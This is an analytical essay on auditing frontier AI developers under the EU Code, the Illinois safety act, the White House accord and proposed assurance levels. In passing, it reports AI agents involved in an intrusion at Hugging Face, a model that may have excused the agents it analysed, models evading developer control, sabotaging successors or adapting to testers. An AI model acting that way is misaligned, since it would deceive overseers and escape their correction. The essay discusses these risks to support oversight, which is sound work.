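The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers had questioned that interpretation in October. The dispute matters for auditors because the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. If the law proves narrower than the Code, a signatory could break its commitments during testing without breaking the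 law.

### Should developers define their own tiers?

Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces the Act using definitions it has little power over, because developers largely decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions involve values but can look purely technical. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in some capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but OpenAI didn't have to say that it was judging which error was worse.

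The way refusals are counted can change the score substantially. Suppose the model completed 48 of 100 attacks in the hacking test, failed at 40 and refused 12. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 48%, leaving them out gives 55%, and counting them as successes gives 60%. A score of 60% puts the model in tier 2 before the developer has added any safety margin.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such judgements, and require each developer to record what it decided and why. She doesn't want regulators to prescribe the decisions, but the records would let the Office compare companies. If four of them counted refusals as successes and a fifth counted them as failures, the Office could ask the fifth to explain its choice.

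There are good reasons to let developers set the tiers for now. They know their own models best, and tests go out of date quickly, as Cybench did. The Code's drafters wrote that the most effective safety methods were still evolving, and they wanted to leave room for better ones. They also doubted that the Office had enough staff, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

As with Anthropic's thresholds, these are better reasons to let developers choose the tests than to let them decide how much harm is acceptable, such as how many hospitals criminals could shut down. The Office could leave the tests to developers but require them to state the level of harm each tier is meant to prevent. It could then challenge a company whose limit was far looser than its competitors'.

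Disclosure also helps only if the information is true. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The Office already has the legal authority to run a developer's hacking test itself, but it needs skilled staff and enough computing power.

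## Audit requirements in Illinois, California and the White House accord

Signatories to the EU's Code mostly check their own compliance with their frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require the largest frontier developers to pay an outsider to check this every year. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond both.

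Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws are now similar enough to act as a national standard, because developers will operate in all three. That may be true of the provisions they share, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement.

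From January 1, 2027, companies must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and protect whistleblowers. Starting a year later, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

### Which companies must hire an auditor

Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run, which fixes one weakness of earlier compute thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

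6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the Act applies. The computing power that the model uses to answer questions doesn't count.

The audit applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the audit by moving its lab into a small subsidiary. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but they do not need a framework or an auditor.

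The revenue threshold exempts companies that could not afford an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it has much revenue. A start-up with revenue of $450 million in 2028 and $900 million in 2029 would become a large developer on January 1, 2030. It would have to hire an auditor starting 90 days later, but it could have released its most dangerous model a year earlier.

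### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm. A frontier model must be likely enough to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. In the incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

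- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how severe the harm must be, but it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability. One developer might dismiss a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people while another treats it as the most important risk in its framework, and the Act would give an auditor little basis for correcting either. The definition determines which dangers a framework must address, but Illinois doesn't require developers to keep catastrophic risk below any level.

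That list of dangers is narrower than the one in the EU's Code and omits large-scale manipulation. If the criminal gang in the earlier example directs the model step by step as it breaks into hospital networks, the model isn't acting without human oversight, so the risk could fall outside the Illinois definition no matter how many patients die.

The Act also doesn't define "incident" in the phrase "single incident." Suppose a model acting on its own attacks 30 hospitals in a week, and two patients die at each. The 60 deaths exceed the limit if the attacks count as one incident, but if each attack is a separate incident, two deaths are far below it. The developer will be the first to interpret the word, when it writes its framework.

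One exclusion works as a baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). So a developer can't excuse its model for giving out a dangerous recipe on the grounds that a rival's model does too. This sensible rule should limit risk creep, but it will become harder to apply as people post more model output on ordinary websites.

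### What the auditor does

In its framework, the developer must describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models that only its staff use. Covering internal use should help prevent an error that Brundage and colleagues described, in which an auditor clears the public product while staff work with a riskier version.

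Each year the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also covers the reports published with new models and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on whistleblowers and on reporting serious incidents are in other sections, so the required audit doesn't cover them. The incident rules also have a large gap, because a developer must report a theft of model weights within 72 hours only if the theft results in death or injury.

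The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists for the job. The state doesn't license auditors or keep an approved list.

**Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest or set a minimum size. A strict reading might disqualify a firm whose partners hold a few shares in a developer through a pension fund, while a loose one might allow a firm to earn $2 million from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it. The loose reading is more worrying because such an auditor would have a lot to lose from an unfavourable report. The draft ISO/IEC rules for certifiers explicitly forbid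 this combination of auditing and advising.

**Access.** The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for material that might help a thief or a weapon-maker, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to document evidence for findings. The Act refers to "materials" and doesn't separately mention interviews or tests of the model. Auditors will have to argue that these are included, and they should do so because, in Chiodo's experience, access to people matters more than access to documents.

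In the audit report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends how to prevent them. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the method used. The lead auditor signs it.

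New York City's hiring audits often left readers unsure whose data an auditor had used and how, so the requirement to explain the method is an improvement. The terms "substantially" and "material" are harder to apply. Accountants start with a percentage of profit when they judge what is material. A safety auditor has no similar starting point for deciding whether a developer deviated materially by publishing one report two days late or by releasing one model without the required sign-off.

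### What the public and the state can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

The developer redacts the report, and the state also receives the redacted copy. Officials at the emergency management agency and the attorney general's office can request access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The Act doesn't clearly entitle these officials to an unredacted report, though legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, because another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from freedom of information requests.

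If an auditor finds that a developer's filters miss most harmful requests in one language, the public shouldn't learn which language until the developer has fixed the problem. Officials responsible for emergencies probably should know sooner, but under these rules they might have to rely on the developer's goodwill or go to court to find out.

The auditor has no deadline either. A developer must "annually retain" a third party, and the 30 days start when the developer receives the report. A company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 could wait until well into 2029 to publish anything.

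Illinois's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, for violations such as skipping the audit or making false statements about catastrophic risk, of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The penalty may not exceed the cost of the audit. AstraZeneca's light-touch ethics audit took about 2,000 hours, which at an assumed $500 an hour would cost $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for skipping a first audit. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the penalties would.

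### How a weak framework can pass

The attorney general can also seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is the Act's greatest strength. But it also means a developer takes on more legal risk by writing a strict framework than a lax one.

Two hypothetical developers, Larch and Rowan, have equally capable models. Each runs a trial in which beginners use its model to plan a biological attack, and experts score the plans out of 100. The beginners average 74 in both trials.

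| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which a model needs extra safeguards | 90 | 50 |
| Safeguards required at a score of 74 | Training the model to refuse | Filters that stop at least 99% of a red team's harmful requests |
| What the company did | Trained the model to refuse | Released the model with filters that stop 98.5% |
| Harmful requests answered, out of 1,000 | 200 | 15 |
| Auditor's likely finding | Substantial compliance | Material deviation |

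Larch defined a threshold, ran the test, obtained the right signatures and published its reports on time. Its model answers 13 times as many harmful requests as Rowan's, but the auditor has no deviation to report. Rowan missed its own target by half a percentage point and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Rowan could also pass next year by raising its threshold from 50 to 90, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

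Larch's auditor could still challenge the threshold in two ways. A developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so if most developers set this threshold near 50, the auditor could ask Larch to explain why it chose 90. Thresholds under the Act are also meant to identify dangerous models, and the auditor could argue that a threshold of 90 doesn't do this. But Larch only has to describe its approach to standards, and it could meet that requirement by writing that it reviews them every year and adopts those it considers suitable. The recommendations in the auditor's report concern how to ensure compliance, so nobody is obliged to tell the public that the framework itself is weak.

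The Act also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". In the United States, that phrase is the name of the rules that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues for audits of financial statements. They cover matters such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence and keeping records. An auditor of frontier AI can usefully apply all of this, but the rules contain nothing specific to frontier safety, such as a limit on how many harmful requests a filter may miss.

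The phrase might still help, because the AICPA's separate standards for examining subjects other than accounts let an accountant take on a job only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete. "We apply appropriate safeguards to models with significant capabilities" would probably fail that test, and an auditor who took the standards seriously might refuse to give an opinion until the developer wrote something more definite. The standards would help less with Larch's framework, which is objective and measurable but sets its threshold in the wrong place. An argument about whether it is "relevant" or "complete" would quickly turn into an argument about acceptable risk.

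Legislators had a reason to leave the thresholds to developers, since a test written into law in 2026 might have been obsolete by the first audit in 2028. Because both frameworks are published, anyone can see that Larch tolerates far more than Rowan, and journalists, customers and insurers may ask why.

They can compare frameworks only if the frameworks are detailed, though, and the Act gives developers a reason to be vague here too. A developer can easily keep a promise to run "appropriate" tests, but it might break a promise to run a trial with 50 beginners, perhaps for a good reason, such as a better test becoming available. A reasonable amount of detail would let two competent auditors, working separately, reach the same finding about the same company. That requires the developer to state the threshold, the minimum quality of the test and the rule for unclear results. The developer could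 put the prompts, tasks and software in a technical annex that staff can improve without breaking the framework.

### Who is qualified to audit

California's SB 813 calls for criteria, due by January 2028, for designating the organisations that verify AI. Another California measure, AB 1405, calls for a register of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 calls only for a study of licensing.

A register, the more modest of California's two ideas, would list the firms that offer audits so that clients could look them up. New York City never provided one for its hiring audits. Designation could do more, because the state could reject unqualified auditors and remove those that never find a fault. The timing would also suit Illinois, where developers must begin hiring auditors in the month that California's criteria are due.

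Even a highly competent auditor would find Larch in substantial compliance when comparing the company with Larch's own framework. Criteria for auditors would change this result only if they also required the auditor to judge the framework against an external standard.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without passing a law. *AISN #83* reports that President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

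According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to four voluntary steps, which include adopting "robust internal controls", having an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. The controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and stop models from hacking into other systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that oversight staff should have enough authority to do this.

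This assignment is better than the one in Illinois in one respect, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls work as well as whether the company followed its own procedure. If Larch's controls were supposed to prevent help with biological weapons and its model answered 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, it would be hard for an auditor to say that the controls worked.

But the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

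Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's Act if the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent. The federal document must require independent audits, so a voluntary accord presumably doesn't qualify. If Congress made the accord binding in its present form, the accord's audit rules would still have to meet the equivalence test on matters such as access and conflicts of interest.

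### Hiring auditors by December 31

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published a timetable, which appears in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
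| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The companies therefore have four weeks to hire an auditor, a year ahead of Illinois's requirement. As Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. If an audit began on January 1 and took 14 weeks, as AstraZeneca's did, it would end in early April, more than two months after the board committee's first meeting, so the committee would have to review compliance at that meeting using the company's own account.

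The order of the steps is also awkward, because each company hires its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This could work well if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later be judging its own work. Otherwise, the auditor will be applying standards that its client wrote after choosing it.

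Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for defining neither the auditor's independence nor its qualifications. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited auditors. Her objection is still sound, because a company could satisfy the accord as written by hiring a consultancy that already advises it on safety. Even the brief Illinois rules on financial interests and technical experience would exclude some unsuitable firms.

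Neither Illinois nor the published timetable specifies how deep an audit must go. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Testing whether controls work

Accountants have long audited controls, and some of their experience could add detail to the accord's instructions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AICPA's partner in an AI assurance offering, describes several layers of checks for institutions that deploy AI. The team that owns a system first shows what it is for, what could go wrong, how the controls work and what risk remains. A separate team then challenges that account, including the tests and thresholds. Internal auditors assess whether the controls are suitably designed and, where relevant, operating effectively,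 and qualified outsiders carry out the final check.

A control's design and its operation can fail separately. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every download of its model weights. If one manager has two accounts and can approve a download twice, the design is faulty, even if nobody has ever done it. If the design is sound but 12 of last year's 400 downloads had only one approval, the control failed in operation 3% of the time. An auditor can find the first fault in a day by examining the system, but needs records from a whole period to find the second. The auditors whom the six companies hire in December could examine the design of new controls fairly soon, but would have to wait months for enough records to judge whether the controls had worked.

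The same method is harder to apply to a threshold. An auditor can establish that a company's filter always switches on when a model scores 90 without learning whether 90 is too high. In AIUC's scheme, the separate function in the second layer challenges thresholds before internal or external auditors become involved, and at Larch, the company's own employees would do this.

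## AI Assurance Levels and the confidence an audit gives

Each company that signed the White House accord could call either three weeks of testing or three years of inspection by its auditor an external audit. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of a report could tell how much confidence to place in its conclusion. They borrowed the idea from other industries, where auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. AALs are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed for the EU's Code. Those levels cover only the access evaluators get.

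### The four levels

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
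| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Some of the systems' inner workings, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Months at least | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | Every model in full, training data, safety-related messages, and authority to examine anything | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size |
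| AAL-4, very high | The same, including the hardware | Logs that reveal tampering, and visits at short notice | Continuous | Very little, though an entirely new trick could still succeed | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but can't tell whether staff do what the company's documents say. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields wouldn't count this as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model tested is the one the public uses. The auditor can then expose careless work and selective reporting of favourable results, but would probably miss a whole training run that the company hid.

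Auditors at AAL-3 would catch most concealment. Someone other than the company would pay them, and an oversight body would receive their unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. AAL-4 resembles arms control. Several independently chosen teams would work at the company, inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. According to the proposal, this level may be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

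Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January they said that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and evaluators standardised their methods. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and gave 2027 as a possible date for both if major investment began soon.

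The proposal's cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the upper levels. Illinois starts to require audits when a developer has $500 million in revenue, and $1 million would be 0.2% of that. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, who do this kind of work and could benefit from more demand for it, helped write the proposal. Even so, the cost looks small compared with the harms at issue.

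Confidence in a report also declines as the company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and monitoring the systems' everyday behaviour automatically. Each report would include the conditions under which its conclusions no longer hold.

### How safe and how sure

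Auditors have to report both how safe the company or model appears and how sure they are of that judgment. The two are easy to confuse. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. This criticism was about the evidence, and the risk may well have been low anyway.

A good result from a shallow audit can be less reassuring than a mixed result from a deeper one. Suppose 40% of developers have a serious hidden fault, such as a powerful internal model that nobody monitors. One company, Alder, hires an auditor at AAL-1, who would find such a fault 30% of the time. Another company, Hazel, hires one at AAL-2, who would find it 90% of the time. Alder's report lists no faults, while Hazel's lists three minor ones, such as late paperwork, and no serious one.

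chance of a serious fault at Alder = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 32%

chance of a serious fault at Hazel = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 6%

Alder's perfect report lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 40% to 32%. The calculation for Hazel assumes that minor faults are no more common at companies with a serious fault than at others. If they were twice as common at companies with a serious fault, the chance at Hazel would be about 12%, still well below Alder's 32%.

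A customer who compared only the lists of faults would choose Alder. Any law or contract that requires a clean report without specifying an assurance level therefore gives companies a reason to buy the shallowest audit they can find.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The inquiry is a useful test of how much a few people can learn in a short time with unusually good records. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between July 29 and August 16.

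The investigation was originally planned for two days. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had the 1.2 million message board entries that the agents had written to one another. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit. The investigators learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was one agent's name.

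Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, while three people working 12-hour days for six days have 216 hours between them.

The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of free credits, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but said they had to defer to the model to a substantial extent.

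GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to be involved in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agent's conduct look better than it was. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but couldn't rule it out. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis, though OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

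The investigators were able to check whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. This is ordinary audit work, and it gives readers better evidence of completeness than OpenAI's word alone.

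Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

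METR has not graded the inquiry on the AAL scale, which is meant for audits. The comparison below is an interpretation.

| Feature | What the investigators had | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Below AAL-1 |
| Scope | One incident and seven questions | AAL-1 at most |
| Records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | AAL-2 |
| Use of the main model | None | Below AAL-1 |
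| Trust in the company | OpenAI's account of the data, partly checked by sampling | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Payment | No fee, but free credits | Partly AAL-3 |

AAL-1 seems the fairest overall grade, because the terms excluded some questions and excellent transcripts can't make up for that. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements for a thorough inquiry include running every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. The investigators could do neither. They could describe in detail what happened during one week in July, but their evidence is of little use in judging whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat.

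### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to address the shortage of time by embedding outside evaluators in the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) describes evaluators who would work on Anthropic's premises with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

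The arrangement with METR began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. But it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

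The best argument for having auditors work closely with a company is that much of the danger arises before outsiders normally start testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging its successor. Some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and an outsider with only API access can't check whether monitoring covers every internal use. The argument holds even though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

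Evaluators on site can also study records of staff using a model for ordinary work, which may partly avoid the problem of models that adapt to the tester. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, warned that access isn't enough. EconoTimes reports that she also wants methods consistent enough for people to compare results, and evaluators with suitable expertise.

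METR published two assessments of Anthropic on November 5, three weeks after the October announcement. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for such a specific disagreement.

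The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The redaction terms let Anthropic redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate commercial concern and arguably a safety concern too. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

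But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could weigh them, while readers have to accept METR's judgement, so the assessment supports less confidence for readers than for people who saw the evidence. Anthropic's right to redact in this case also covered any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories that EconoTimes describes. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the board, executives and in some cases regulators. They also suggest that auditors count it against a company if it refuses them access without good reason.

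The other main objection is capture, which happens when people who are supposed to check a company come to share its interests. This can happen even if the company pays them no fee. Donations fund METR, for example, but companies supply the access and tokens that its work depends on. A group that lost its access after a critical report would keep its donors but have much less to evaluate. The Illinois rules on auditors' financial interests might well not cover this kind of dependence.

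In its report on the OpenAI incident, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and was aware that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Its relationships with companies also influenced how it designed the process for an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

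Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the bank examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because an examiner represents a regulator and the bank can't ask her to leave, while evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right of entry would do more to answer the objection about capture than any promise by the company.

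### What internal auditors could add

A developer can also have an internal audit function, a team of employees who check the company's controls and, in a well-designed system, report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check.

Internal auditors are at the company all year. If staff began in February to download model weights with only one approval, an internal team that reviewed the records every week could stop it within days, whereas an outside auditor who arrived in December might only discover it then. Internal auditors can also read the most sensitive files without the risk of carrying secrets to a competitor, so their report to the board needs few redactions. They may already know about internal models and special versions that an outsider examining the public product would miss.

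An outside auditor can use an internal team's work without taking it on trust. Suppose the internal team examines 1,000 downloads and approves 990. The auditor rechecks 60 of the 990, chosen at random. If all 60 are in order, the auditor can be 95% confident that the internal team wrongly approved fewer than about 5% of the 990. The auditor can then spend the remaining time on harder questions, such as whether two approvals are enough.

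The company still controls these employees' pay and careers, and the public rarely sees what they write, so their work can't replace an outside audit. The board committee in the White House accord would at least let them report to people above the executives who approve releases.

### Assurance without a threshold

The four levels grade an auditor's access, time and methods, but they don't define how much risk is acceptable. The proposal's sample conclusions all leave that decision to someone other than the auditor. At AAL-2 the auditor confirms that the company followed its release rule, at AAL-3 that no secret training run exceeded "the agreed threshold", and at AAL-4 that the company is complying with "the agreed restrictions".

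Larch, the invented developer whose model answered 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, complied with its own lax framework. An auditor at AAL-4 could confirm that compliance almost beyond doubt, and Larch could then advertise the scale's highest grade. Brundage and colleagues recognise that an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. But customers may well take "very high assurance" to mean "very safe", much as they might misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

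The wider proposal partly answers the objection, because auditors would also apply outside standards and could define their own metrics and criteria. The outside standards would help with Larch if industry best practice included a number for harmful requests. If it didn't, the auditor would have to choose one, and two auditors could choose differently.

Even a regulator that set a limit on harm would need something like the AAL scale. Hazel's audit left a 6% chance of a serious hidden fault. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a day without service, but it is hard to accept if the fault could help someone release a pathogen. The regulator would therefore have to specify both the limit and the assurance level at which developers must show they meet it, such as no more than 50 expected deaths a year, demonstrated at AAL-2.
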